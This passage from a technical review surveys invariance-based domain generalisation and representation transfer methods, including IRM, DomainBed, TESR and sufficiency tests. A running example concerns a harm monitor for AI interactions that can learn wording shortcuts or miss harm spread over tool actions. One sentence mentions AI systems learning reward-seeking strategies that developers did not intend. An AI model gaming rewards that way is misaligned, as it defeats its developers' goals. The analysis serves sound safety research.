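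### Reweighting, and its limits

A common reply is to replace invariance of the overall distribution of R(X) with class-conditional invariance, which requires the distribution of R(X) for each answer to be the same across sources. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that when base rates differ, no representation can satisfy both kinds of invariance if the distributions of R(X) for the different answers are linearly independent.

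To prove this for two answers, let P₁ and P₀ be the distributions of R(X) among harmful and benign requests. Class-conditional invariance makes each of them the same in both sources. The overall distribution of R(X) is then 0.5P₁ + 0.5P₀ in one source and 0.1P₁ + 0.9P₀ in the other. These are equal only if P₁ = P₀, and in that case R carries no information about harm.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) introduced this approach. Generalized label shift means that the base rates change between sources but the distribution of R(X) given Y does not. A developer can then correct for the base rates by reweighting. To match the 50% source to the 10% base rate, the developer gives each harmful case a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each benign case 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After reweighting, aligning the two distributions of R(X) no longer forces any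 error.

Reweighting does not guarantee success, however. In the example with inputs between −1 and 2, half of the answers are yes in both the source and the target, so all the weights equal 1 and reweighting changes nothing. The aligned representation still reverses the answers because class-conditional invariance fails, and nobody can check that invariance directly without target labels.

Another option is to require invariant prediction. In the example with Y = X + noise, this doesn't conflict with sufficiency, because R(X) = X satisfies both. More generally, the whole input satisfies invariant prediction whenever the sources differ only by covariate shift. When the sources have different base rates, though, invariant prediction conflicts with class-conditional invariance. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm given R(X) are the base odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Class-conditional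 invariance makes this ratio the same in both sources, so if the base odds differ, the odds given R(X) must differ too, unless R identifies every harmful request with certainty.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant prediction comes from causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that predictions based on the causes of Y generally keep working when someone intervenes on the inputs, while predictions based on other correlations may not. They collect all models that predict equally well in every experimental setting. This set contains the causal model with high probability.

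Invariant prediction works when the inputs are meaningful variables such as dose or age, but single pixels are rarely causes of Y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore aims to learn a representation R for which the same head is optimal in every source. With squared loss, this requires the average of Y at each value of R(X) to be the same in all the sources where that value occurs. This condition is slightly weaker than that of invariant prediction, which requires the whole distribution of Y to be the same.

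Searching over R while checking that the head is optimal in each source is difficult, so the practical version uses a penalty. With L_s for the loss in source s, it minimises

Σₛ [ L_s(f) + λ · (d/dw L_s(w·f) at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether the loss in source s would fall if all predictions were slightly larger or smaller. A large λ requires the derivative to be close to zero in every source.

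The standard test is coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each image is red or green, and some labels are deliberately wrong. In the original version, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The colour does so 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, work out the ideal solutions for a simplified version whose only inputs are the digit class and the colour. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the sources, relies mostly on colour and gets 90% of the test cases wrong. Invariant risk minimisation uses only the digit and does as well on the test data as on the sources.

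An invariant representation would not have removed the colour. The two answers are equally common, so half of the images are red in every source, including the test data. Colour on its own therefore has the same distribution in all of them, even though its relationship to the answer reverses.

Which condition helps depends on how the data were generated. Federici and colleagues tried all three on coloured MNIST and on two modified versions. Invariant prediction and class-conditional invariance both reduced the test error on the original. In one modified version, the source also affected which digits were common, and only invariant prediction worked. In the other, the source affected how common each answer was. No representation could achieve invariant prediction there, but class-conditional invariance worked. These results come from optimising the conditions directly. Networks trained with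 the practical penalty were far from the best solution on both modified versions, even the one where invariant prediction worked when optimised directly.

### Known failures

Kamath and colleagues found that a small change to the example makes the practical method fail. The digit now indicates the right answer 90% of the time, and the colour does so 80% of the time in one source and 75% in the other. The problem should be easier because the digit is the better guide in both sources. The table gives the losses (half the squared error, with answers coded as 1 and −1), using a very large λ for the practical version.

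| Predictor | First source | Second source | Test data, colour right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version uses colour more than ordinary training does, and it is worse on the test data. This happens because the penalty measures only errors in the overall scale of the predictions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. When digit and colour both point to 1, the practical version predicts 0.96. The average answer in such cases is 0.95 in the first source but 0 in the test data, so the prediction is far too confident there. When digit and colour disagree, it is far too cautious. These errors cancel exactly, so the penalty stays at zero even on the test data. Adding more sources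 doesn't help if the colour is right more than 72% of the time in all of them.

The failure was milder with real networks and images, where the practical version did about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the exact method is fragile. In a finite sample, every correlation differs slightly from its true value, so probably no useful predictor is exactly invariant.

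In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze how many sources the method needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship to the answer in every source, and d others have a different relationship in each. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, the method finds the right predictor when there are more than d sources. With d sources or fewer, there is generally a predictor that uses the unstable features, meets the invariance requirement and has a lower error on the sources than the right one, so the method selects it instead.

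For example, suppose there are two sources and two unstable features, each with variance 1. The features' means among harmful cases are (3, 1) in the first source and (1, 3) in the second, and the signs are reversed among benign cases. Neither feature predicts harm in the same way in both sources, but their sum does, because its mean among harmful cases is 4 in each. A third source with means (−2, −1) would show that the sum is unstable too, because its mean there would be −3. With d unstable features, such a combination can exist until the number of sources exceeds d. If a few hundred directions in a language model's activations varied in this way, a developer would need more than a few hundred labelled sources to rule it out.

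For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features near the source data and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty is almost zero, and it matches the ideal predictor on nearly all of the source data. On a sufficiently different test source, it behaves like a predictor from ordinary training, and if the correlations there are reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The construction proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Even so, a low penalty on the sources does not guarantee that a predictor will ignore unstable features on inputs far from them.

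### Comparisons with ordinary training

The best-known practical comparison is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020. They trained 45,900 networks, covering nine methods and seven image datasets, and tested each network on a source left out of its training. The methods included at least one for each of the three conditions. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for four of the nine methods. The columns differ in whether settings such as λ were chosen using held-out data from the training sources or data from the test source.

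| Method | Condition | All datasets, chosen on training sources | All datasets, chosen on test source | Coloured MNIST, chosen on training sources | Coloured MNIST, chosen on test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| DANN | Invariant representation | 66.4 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 58.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Invariant prediction | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
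| C-DANN | Class-conditional invariance | 66.1 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 62.0 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. On coloured MNIST, though, invariant risk minimisation has a large advantage if the developer can choose λ using the test source, and none otherwise. The method can find the right predictor in that dataset, but a developer with no target data can't tell which settings produce it, because a predictor that uses colour scores better on the training sources.

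Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their baseline to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). They do not claim that the other methods can never outperform the baseline.

Later papers have mostly tried to repair invariance methods rather than abandon them. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties do harm by raising error on the sources, and proposes minimising the penalty only among predictors that already fit the sources as well as possible. Luo and Ren report better results from combining class-conditional invariance with reweighting. In 2025 Ge and colleagues still expected invariant representations to generalise well to unknown targets. DomainBed's results are now dated and concern image networks of moderate size, so its ranking is a weak guide to methods for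 large language models. But choosing settings without target data is difficult whatever the size of the network.

### Shortcuts that are stable across the sources

Even a method that achieved exact invariant prediction would keep some shortcuts. In the monitor example, real harm (r1) and alarming wording (r2) always occur together in the source data. If a developer divides that data into sources by language, year or customer, the two features still have the same value in every case. Wording therefore predicts harm perfectly in every source and is as invariant as r1. Any penalty computed from the data is the same for a monitor that uses r1 and one that uses r2.

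A new source helps only if it separates r1 from r2. If a third source contains 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones, all in alarming words, then 50% of alarmingly worded requests are harmful there, compared with 100% elsewhere. Invariant prediction now rules out r2 and keeps r1. Ten more sources like the original ones would not have ruled out r2. The same applies to a strategy such as seeking reward, which can work in every training environment without being what the developers wanted.

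Kamath and colleagues give conditions under which invariance across the sources extends to new ones. If the inputs and answers take finitely many values, and the distribution changes analytically with some underlying parameter, then almost any two sources are enough. This is because an analytic function's values on a small interval determine its values everywhere. If the distribution only changes continuously, even infinitely many sources may not be enough, because the relationship can change just outside the range they cover. The source data can't show which case applies.

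A predictor that relies on a genuine, stable feature can also fail when that feature is missing. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that recognises ducks by their webbed feet. The feet are a reliable sign in every source, but they are hidden when a duck is swimming. A classifier that had also learned the beak and tail would still work. Kim and colleagues therefore want training to pick up many invariant features rather than just enough to fit the sources. This makes a predictor more robust to a missing feature, but a rule that favours keeping every stable feature will also keep shortcuts that are stable across the sources.

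A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can address it more directly by changing the data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features, since a predictor trained on altered copies learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. For the monitor, the developer would rewrite harmful requests in calm language and add benign requests in alarming language. This requires knowing that wording is the problem.

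## Methods that carry source regressions to a target classifier

With a few hundred labelled target cases, a statistician can estimate what the source representation lacks. Ge and colleagues designed TESR for this situation. It transfers only a representation and trains a new head on the target data, so the sources can be regressions even when the target is a binary classification.

### The source objective

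TESR first learns one representation R_c for all the sources. It trains a neural network to minimise

Σₛ [ −dCov²(R_c(Xₛ), Yₛ) + λ₁·D(R_c(Xₛ), N(0, I)) ] + λ₂·dCov²(R_c(X), S),

where Xₛ and Yₛ are the inputs and answers in source s, X is an input from the pooled sources, and S records which source it came from. The λs set the weights of the penalties.

The first term rewards dependence between the representation and the answer. It contains no head and no prediction loss. It needs only distances between answers, which exist for measurements and also for labels coded as 0 and 1, so regressions and classifications can use the same formula. If the answer is yes or no and a share p of the cases are yes, the distance covariance simplifies to

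dCov²(R, Y) = 2p²(1 − p)²·D(R₁, R₀),

where R₁ and R₀ are the representations of the yes cases and the no cases. D is the energy distance,

D(U, V) = 2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|,

with U′ and V′ as independent copies of U and V. It is zero exactly when U and V have the same distribution. In a classification, the first term therefore pushes the two groups of cases apart.

The second term uses the same distance to make R_c close to standard normal in each source. The third term penalises dependence between R_c and the source, to make the representation invariant. It adds little, because a representation that is standard normal in every source already has the same distribution in all of them. Dropping it would therefore not remove the conflict between invariance and sufficiency.

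### The target component

Next, TESR freezes R_c and trains a second network, R_t, on the labelled target cases. This network minimises

−dCov²([R_c(X), R_t(X)], Y) + λ₃·dCov²(R_c(X), R_t(X)) + λ₄·D(R_t(X), N(0, I)),

where X and Y now come from the target and the square brackets place the two components side by side. The first term rewards R_t for making the combined representation more informative about Y. The second penalises R_t for depending on R_c, so that the network doesn't spend scarce target data on relearning what the sources have already supplied. The statistician then trains an ordinary classifier on both components.

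Ge and colleagues give a linear example with uncorrelated inputs. One source depends on X1 and X2, another depends on X1 and X3, and the target depends on X1, X2, X3 and X4. R_c then consists of X1, X2 and X3, and R_t only has to add X4. If the sources are unrelated to the target, R_t has to capture everything, and the task is about as hard as without transfer.

They argue that a suitable R_t always exists, because one can take a complete sufficient representation of the target and ignore R_c. But that representation will usually overlap with R_c, which violates the independence requirement. With continuous inputs, one can often avoid this. For example, if X1 and X4 are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, then X4 − 0.5·X1 is independent of X1, and the two together still determine X4.

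With yes-or-no features, there may be no R_t that meets both the independence and sufficiency requirements. In the monitor example, suppose the monitor sees only the three features and R_c is real harm, r1. In deployment, 970 interactions lack r1, and R_t has to single out the 10 of them (about 1%) in which harm is spread over tool actions. Independence would require R_t to single out the same percentage of the 30 interactions that have r1. Those 30 fall into only two kinds, with 20 and 10 cases, so no function of the features can single out 1% of them. TESR penalizes dependence rather than forbidding it, so its result would be a compromise between independence and sufficiency.

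### What the error bound covers

Let r_c and r_t be the numbers of coordinates in the two components, N the total number of source cases and n₀ the number of labelled target cases. Ge and colleagues prove that the target objective exceeds its best possible value by at most about

√r_t · n₀^(−β_t/(2β_t + 1)) + r_c^(1/4) · N^(−β_c/(4β_c + 2)),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the error from learning R_t on the target, and the second is the error inherited from R_c. The numbers β_t and β_c describe how smooth the two components are, averaged over the inputs. If a component has smoothness 1 in k inputs and ignores the rest, its β is 1/k.

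Suppose there are 60 inputs and 1,000 target cases. Learning a full representation of all 60 inputs from the target alone gives a term of 1000^(−1/62), or 0.89. TESR aims for the smaller term that results when R_t depends on only a few inputs. If R_t depends on five, its term is 1000^(−1/7), or 0.37.

However, the source term can cancel it. If R_c depends on all 60 inputs and there are a million source cases, that term is 1,000,000^(−1/124), which is again 0.89. The exponent is half as large as the one for learning from the target alone because the proof bounds the distance between representations by the square root of the gap in the objective. Ge and colleagues state that the source term becomes negligible when N is much larger than n₀, but the exponent in that comparison does not match their theorem. With the theorem's exponent, N has to be much larger than n₀² if the source representation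 is as hard to learn as a full target representation.

The bound also applies to the distance-covariance objective rather than to the classifier's error rate. A small gap in the objective does not guarantee accurate predictions, because distance covariance can score equally sufficient representations differently.

More importantly for safety, the theorem assumes a single distribution of inputs. It describes how the error shrinks as the samples grow, but doesn't cover conditions missing from the samples. In the monitor example, harm spread over tool actions makes up 1% of deployment. A random sample of 50 labelled interactions has a 61% chance of containing no such case, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. If the sample contains none, nothing in it would lead R_t to represent this kind of harm.

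### Sparse heads and three degrees of transfer

A related method, by Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Transfer Learning*, includes the heads in the source training. Each source s has a linear head with weights wₛ, and its answers follow

Y = wₛ·R(X) + noise.

Training minimises the squared prediction error plus penalties that push R towards invariance and a uniform distribution. A further penalty on the absolute size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero. A zero weight means a source does not use that feature, so the heads show which features the sources share and which belong to only one. Squared error can miss a feature that affects only the spread of the answers, but TESR's objective could detect it.

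For the target, the prediction is the sum of two parts,

w_T·R(X) + Q(X).

In a regression this sum is the predicted average, and in a classification a logistic function turns it into a probability. Q is a new function of d* weighted sums of the d original inputs, and it should be independent of R(X). Because the two parts are added, this form is more restrictive than TESR's. For example, it cannot generally represent a new feature whose effect grows with the value of an old one, whereas a classifier trained on both of TESR's components can.

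The form makes it easy to define degrees of transfer. Transfer is "complete" if Q is zero, so the target needs only a new linear head. It is "partial" if the target uses both parts and d* is smaller than d. There is "no transfer" if w_T is zero and Q has to use all the inputs. The table gives the target term of the error bound for each degree, with 60 inputs, smoothness 1, m = 1,000 labelled target cases and, for partial transfer, d* = 5.

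| Degree of transfer | What the target data must supply | Target term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A function of all 60 inputs | m^(−1/126) | 0.95 |
| Partial | A function of 5 weighted sums, and a linear head | m^(−1/16) | 0.65 |
| Complete | A linear head | m^(−1/2) | 0.03 |

These values use the exponents in the paper's theorems, which differ slightly from those in its abstract. They omit constants, so only the comparison between them is meaningful. The last row, for complete transfer, bounds the error in the head's weights, while the other two rows bound the prediction error.

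The differences are large, but each bound also has a source term, n^(−1/124) for n source cases. With a million source cases this term is 0.89, so it dominates the total under complete transfer. Reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10¹⁸⁶ cases. Like other worst-case bounds for functions of many inputs, these are far too pessimistic to predict performance on real data. They do support the qualitative claim that less has to be learned from the target data when the source representation is more complete.

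The theory also requires the source and target inputs to have almost the same distribution. Jiao and colleagues measure the difference by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the source inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. For smoothness up to 2, this distance may be at most about 1/√n, where n is the number of source cases. With inputs between 0 and 1 and a million source cases, the limit is 0.001, up to a constant. This only slightly relaxes earlier theory, which required identical distributions, and it would not cover a change from photographs to sketches.

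### Simulations with regression sources

Ge and colleagues test transfer from regressions to a classifier only in simulations. The main simulation has 60 inputs, four source regressions with 2,000 cases each, and a target classification with 300 labelled cases. The sources and the target share three functions of X1 to X4, with different coefficients. The target also depends on X5, which no source uses, and each source depends on X6 or X7, which the target does not use. The table shows the average accuracy over 100 repetitions.

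| Method | Data for the representation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TESR | Sources and target | 0.784 |
| Earlier distance-covariance method | Target | 0.677 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, then a new head | Sources | 0.653 |
| Ordinary neural network | Target | 0.652 |

TESR's lead is large compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.014 to 0.075. The lead also hardly depends on the number of coordinates in each component, since TESR's accuracy stays between 0.782 and 0.784 with 8, 16, 32 or 64.

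The choice of baselines limits what this result proves. Two of them don't use the source data, and the third cannot add X5 to its representation. A more informative baseline would train an ordinary network on the sources and then fine-tune all its weights on the target. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from TESR's objective and how much from using both sets of data.

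A second simulation spreads the useful information across the source tasks. One target task depends on X1 to X5. Two of the four sources use X1, and the other two use X2, X3 and X4. Another target task, with entirely different inputs, has a similar arrangement. TESR has the highest accuracy on both targets. This supports learning from all the sources together, since no single source covers all the inputs that either target depends on.

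The third simulation shows why transferring a representation can succeed when transferring coefficients would be risky. The sources multiply the shared functions by factors that rise from 1.5 to 4. A larger factor makes the shared functions easier to distinguish from the noise, so the source is better for learning them. Methods that compare coefficients would instead rank the source with the largest factor as the least similar to the target and might discard it. TESR's accuracy rises as these sources are added to the training data, and it remains good when two sources with none of the shared functions are also added.

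In all three simulations, the sources and the target all have the same input distribution, so any representation is invariant across the sources. The simulations vary the task a good deal, but they provide no evidence about covariate shift or about whether the invariance penalty helps.

### Experiments on real data

The first test of TESR on real data involves predicting the expression of one gene, JAM2, from the expression of many others in 13 brain tissues, with 139 to 255 samples per tissue. Ge and colleagues used each tissue in turn as the target and the other 12 as sources. TESR had the lowest squared error in 10 of the 13. This is the only one of their main experiments in which the inputs vary between several sources, but the source and target tasks are all regressions.

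The second test transfers from one classification task to another. The source is CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and the targets are the four styles of PACS, which has seven categories. The table gives the share of images each method classified correctly.

| Target style | TESR | Invariant risk minimisation, then a new head | Distance covariance, target only | Ordinary network, target only |
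|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 0.700 | 0.533 | 0.634 | 0.617 |
| Art painting | 0.488 | 0.401 | 0.336 | 0.411 |
| Cartoon | 0.720 | 0.430 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Sketch | 0.620 | 0.414 | 0.594 | 0.742 |

TESR performs best on three styles, but on sketches it scores 12 points lower than a network trained without source data. The experiment uses only one source, so the invariance penalty between sources is always zero.

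Jiao and colleagues used PACS and three other image datasets, each with four domains such as styles or camera locations. They trained on three domains, then used the fourth as the target, with labels for 80% of its images and the rest kept for testing. Their shared representation and Q start from separate networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. The table gives percentage accuracy for the full method, ordinary training and versions of the method with parts removed.

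| Method | TerraIncognita | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.1 | 94.1 | 82.0 | 79.9 |
| Ordinary source features, new linear head | 82.7 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| Invariant source features, new linear head | 79.7 | 94.3 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| Second network only, trained on the target | 77.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 | 68.4 |
| Both parts, no independence penalty | 79.2 | 94.0 | 84.8 | 79.2 |
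| Full method | 84.2 | 95.7 | 85.3 | 84.0 |

The full method averages 87.3% accuracy, against about 86% for ordinary training, but it is almost three points worse on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. The independence penalty appears to matter most. Adding the second network without the penalty does not improve average accuracy over invariant features alone, and adding the penalty raises accuracy on all four datasets. The evidence that invariance helps is weaker, because invariant source features beat ordinary ones on PACS and VLCS but do worse on the other two datasets and slightly worse on average.

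These accuracies on PACS are far above TESR's, probably because of ImageNet pretraining rather than the transfer method, since even the second network alone reaches 92%. Ordinary classifier training on a very large dataset had already produced a representation that transfers well, and the differences between the special objectives look small in comparison.

The largest gains are in a regression that predicts the wear of a cutting tool from the forces on it. With two tools as sources and a third as the target, the average absolute error falls from 8.68 to 1.22, from 5.54 to 1.47 and from 2.14 to 1.23 in the three cases. However, the comparison method could fit only a linear head to frozen features, while the full method also trained a new network on the target. The comparison doesn't include the new network alone, so the transferred features may account for only part of the improvement.

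### Negative transfer

Whether source data do more harm than good depends on how much target data there is as well as on how similar the tasks are. Suppose there are 60 independent standard normal inputs and

Y = X1 + 0.5·X5 + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. A source representation keeps only X1. Fitting a linear head to it leaves an excess squared error of at least 0.25, because X5 is missing. An ordinary regression on all 60 inputs has no such floor, but it has to estimate 60 coefficients, and its excess error with n target cases is 60/(n − 61).

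| Target cases | Source representation only | All 60 inputs, no transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Transfer helps a great deal with 100 cases, makes no difference with about 300, and does harm with 1,000. A statistician could avoid the harm by adding X5 from the target data, as both methods are meant to do.

The training objective, rather than the source data, may explain TESR's poor result on sketches, which looks like negative transfer. The target-only method that also uses distance covariance reached 0.594, and adding the source raised accuracy to 0.620. Both scored far below the network trained with an ordinary classification loss. Ge and colleagues suggest instead that sketches are simple enough for a small model and that texture from other images is of little use. TESR's weaker result on TerraIncognita isn't clear evidence of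 negative transfer either, because the method that beat it there was ordinary training rather than a network trained on the target alone.

Some methods try to prevent negative transfer by choosing which source data to use. *Transfer Learning with Heterogeneous Feature Spaces in Linear Regression* (Zheng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) allows some sources to lack inputs that the target has, as when hospitals record different variables. Its method fills in the missing inputs, then weights each source case by how plausible its answer is under the target's coefficients relative to the source's own. It also leaves out unsuitable cases. The method first estimates the target's coefficients from target data, so the protection depends on having some.

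A simpler safeguard is to compare predictions with and without transfer on held-out target cases, though small samples limit this check too. With 50 held-out cases and 80% accuracy, the standard error is almost six percentage points, so a loss of two or three points would be hard to detect.

### Testing whether a source representation is sufficient

A statistician can test whether the source representation omits information that would help predict the target's answer, instead of comparing accuracies. *Testing Sufficiency for Transfer Learning* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test for linear representations. The source task has K + 1 categories, so its logistic model has K weight vectors on the p inputs. The target is a yes-or-no logistic model with one weight vector θ. The source representation is sufficient for the target if θ is a linear combination of the K source vectors.

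The test looks for a pattern in the errors:

1. Fit the K weight vectors on the source data.
2. Use them to reduce each target input to K numbers, and fit a logistic head to these numbers.
3. For each target case i, compute the residual eᵢ, which is the answer (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.
4. Compute

   T = Σ eᵢeⱼ(Xᵢ·Xⱼ) / √(2 Σ eᵢ²eⱼ²(Xᵢ·Xⱼ)²),

   where both sums run over all pairs of different cases.
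5. Reject sufficiency at the 5% level if T is above 1.645.

If the representation is sufficient, the residuals are unrelated to the inputs, so their positive and negative products tend to cancel. If the representation lacks a useful feature, cases with similar values of that feature tend to have residuals of the same sign, which makes their products positive and raises T.

In simulations with sufficient representations, the test wrongly rejected sufficiency between 2.8% and 6.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The simulations used 200 to 500 target cases, 1,000 to 3,000 inputs and at least 400,000 source cases. Lin and colleagues also found that the test detects insufficiency more often when the missing feature has a stronger effect or the target sample is larger.

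Even so, the test can easily fail to detect a single missing feature, because T adds up chance variation from all p inputs. For n target cases and independent inputs with variance 1, a missing feature with coefficient δ raises the average of T to at most about nδ²/(4√(2p)). If p = 2,000 and δ = 1, so that an increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplies the odds by 2.7, the test would detect the missing feature at most about 20% of the time with 200 target cases and at most about 63% of the time with 500. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of sufficiency.

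The real-data example is weak evidence for the method. Lin and colleagues used ImageNet as the source and 15,000 pictures of dogs and cats as the target, with inputs taken from a late layer of six trained networks. The p-values ranged from 0.69 to 0.85, and the classifiers were 98% to 99% accurate. Sufficiency is plausible here because ImageNet's 1,000 categories include many breeds of dog and several kinds of cat. But the theory requires n²p/N to be close to zero, where N is the number of source cases, and here it is at least 360,000. The simulations also failed to meet this condition, with values from 50 to about 1,900, yet the test still worked reasonably well, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

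The large number of categories also biases T downward. Fitting the head by maximum likelihood makes the residuals exactly uncorrelated with the K numbers the head uses, but the correction for chance covers all p inputs. The bias is small in the simulations, where K is 8, but here K is 999 and p is 2,048 or 4,096. It makes a rejection less likely and may help explain why all six p-values are above 0.5.

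The test compares the K numbers with the inputs it receives, which in this example are a network's features rather than the original images. If the network has already discarded something useful, the test cannot detect the loss, even with more data. Lin and colleagues leave nonlinear representations to future work.

### Sharing a direction when the inputs differ

Some statistical work gives up generality for stronger conclusions. *Representation Transfer Learning for Semiparametric Regression (2024)* uses shared representations to account for confounding variables, which allows valid inferences about one main effect in the target, such as how strongly a treatment affects an outcome. It does not address prediction under new conditions.

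Tian (2026), in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models*, allows each source and the target to have a different distribution of inputs. The price is that the representation has only one dimension. In each domain,

Y = f(α·X) + noise,

where α is a direction in the space of inputs and f is an unknown curve. The curves may differ completely between domains, but the directions should differ in only a few coordinates.

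The method estimates the direction without knowing the curve. It relies on the identity

E[Y·s(X)] = E[f′(α·X)]·α,

where s(X) is minus the gradient of the log density of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, s(X) is simply X. If Y = (α·X)³ plus noise, the average of Y·X is 3α, and a different increasing curve gives a different positive multiple of α. Each domain uses its own s, which is how the method handles different input distributions. It fails for Y = (α·X)² with normal inputs, because the slope f′ averages to zero. Sliced inverse regression has the same weakness.

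The sources share only their estimated directions and no raw data. Tian averages these directions and compares the result with a rough estimate from the target. The method keeps the source value where the two differ only slightly, since the difference may be noise, and moves towards the target's value where they differ a lot. A small neural network then learns the target's curve. The formal model assumes noise that is independent of the inputs, which excludes yes-or-no answers, although the identity itself needs only the average of Y for each input. Correcting the direction and learning the new curve both require labelled target cases.

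## When the target task uses a different kind of predictor

Learning only a new head for the target task saves a lot of labelled data, but it can fail in two ways. Training on the source tasks may drop a feature that the target task needs, or it may keep the feature in a form that the target's head cannot use. The second failure becomes a serious risk when the source heads are more flexible than the target's head.

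### What diverse source tasks save

*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies t source tasks with n labelled cases each, followed by a target task with m cases. All tasks have the same distribution of inputs. In task j, the answer depends on the input X through fⱼ(R(X)), where R is a representation shared by all tasks and fⱼ is the task's own head. The learner first fits R and the source heads together, then freezes R and fits a new head to the target cases.

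Let C(H) be the complexity of the set of representations the learner can choose from, and C(F) the complexity of the set of heads. For many models, the number of parameters is a rough guide to both. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the target loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

(1/ν)·√((C(H) + t·C(F))/(nt)) + √(C(F)/m).

Without the source tasks, the bound is √((C(H) + C(F))/m). Suppose R has a million parameters, each head has 100, and there are 50 source tasks. The source data then have to determine 1,005,000 parameters in total, but the target data only have to determine 100. Extra cases for the same source tasks reduce the source error here, whereas in an earlier general theory only extra tasks did.

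The number ν measures task diversity, which is the condition that all of this rests on. Take any candidate representation R′ and give each source task the best head for it. Compared with the true representation, R′ causes some average extra loss on the sources. It also causes some extra loss on the target task for which it is worst. The source tasks are diverse if, for every R′,

extra target loss ≤ (average extra source loss)/ν + ε,

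where ε is a small allowance. A representation that does well on the sources then cannot do badly on any target the theory covers. If ν is close to zero, the guarantee is worthless. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning*, a later paper, extends the same kind of bound to models that generate data. 

### Features that no source task uses

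With linear heads, the diversity ν is, up to a constant, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where the rows of A are the weights of the source heads. Suppose R(X) consists of two features, u₁ and u₂, and the target is u₂, so its head is (0, 1).

| Source heads | Smallest eigenvalue | How to obtain the target head |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (2, 0) | 0 | Impossible |
| (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 0.003 | 10 × [(1, 0.1) − (1, 0)] |
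| (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.27 | (1, 1) − (1, 0) |

The heads (1, 0) and (2, 0) both ignore u₂. A representation that replaces u₂ with a constant fits both tasks perfectly, so the target gains nothing from them, however many cases they have. Training might still keep u₂ by accident, but the source loss does not depend on whether it does. Adding the head (1, 1) fixes this. Adding (1, 0.1) also fixes it in principle, but recovering u₂ then multiplies any error in the source predictions by ten, and the source term of the bound is about 100 times as large as with (1, 1).

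In the monitor example, harm spread over tool actions (r3) corresponds to u₂. Adding fifty tasks that classify single messages by topic, severity or language would not change this. Adding a task that labels whole sequences of tool actions could, if its data include harmful sequences. If r3 is absent from every case, the weight a source head gives it does not affect any prediction. Tripuraneni and colleagues rule out this gap in the data by assuming that all tasks share the same input distribution.

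Source tasks need at least k linear heads to span a representation with k features. A single classification task can supply many heads. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (Shimizu, 2026) treats a classifier with T + 1 categories as T source tasks, one for each category's score relative to a baseline. ImageNet's 1,000 categories therefore give 999 heads. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so those heads cannot span all of them. The large version of the language model BERT has 1,024 features and predicts one of about 30,000 tokens, so it has enough heads, though they could still be nearly redundant.

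Some targets need only some of the features. For linear heads, Shimizu proves that a target is safe if its weights are a linear combination of the source heads' weights. This condition is also necessary if the set of possible representations includes ones that drop an unused direction.

A high score on the source task does not show which other features training kept. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) compared nine pairs of networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 categories. Within a pair, source performance differed by only 0.0036 on average, but performance on new tasks with few labels differed by 0.17. The network that did better on the new tasks had an additional training objective, to keep distinctions that the anticipated tasks would need. In a further test on tasks of the anticipated kind, this objective again added 0.17 with few labels. With the full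 target data it added only 0.02, and the confidence interval included zero. Keeping the needed features seems to matter most when target labels are scarce.

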